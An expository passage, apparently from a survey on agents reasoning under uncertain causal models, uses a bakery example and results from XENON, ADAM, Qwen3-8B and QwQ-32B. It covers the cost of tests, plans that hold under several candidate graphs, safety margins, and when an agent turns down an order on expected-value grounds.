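Deliberate tests take time and money that the agent could spend on its task. Suppose a Saturday trip to the oven costs €5, and weekend baking would earn an extra €10 a week. Even if the weekday rule has only a 5% chance of being false, the expected earnings cover the cost of the trip in ten weeks. Choosing better tests can also take more computation. The "opposites" prompt increased Qwen3-8B's output per turn in the number game by 58%, although it reduced QwQ-32B's by 17%. XENON needs more steps when it has more actions to rule out. It took about 1,400 steps to learn the text version of Minecraft with three possible actions, but about 10,000 with 45.

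An agent can also keep several candidate graphs and look for a plan that works under all of them. After the €8 shortfall on the first day, one graph might put the oven's cost at €4 per hour and another at €8 for each day it runs. The bakery has €2 left, so it needs a deposit from the café of €2 under the first graph and €6 under the second. A €6 deposit covers both, and the next bill will show which graph is right. But the agent has to simulate every plan again for each extra graph, and neither graph will help if the real cause is theft from the till.

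A safety margin can protect a plan without identifying the mistake, as the larger deposit and XENON's growing quantities do. Lee and colleagues found that margins could be too small or too large. In MineRL, XENON learned less well when it increased quantities by one or four at each revision than when it increased them by its usual two. A version of ADAM that tried to collect eight of every resource before attempting anything new did even worse. Its controller never gathered more than seven pieces of gold in one round, so the agent never got to try a new item.

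Sometimes the agent should decline to act. If an order would earn €9 but a failure would cost €21, accepting it makes sense only if the chance of success is above 70%. An agent that is unsure of its graph may therefore have to turn down work it could have done. It should at least ask the oven's owner about Saturdays before it gives up weekend baking.
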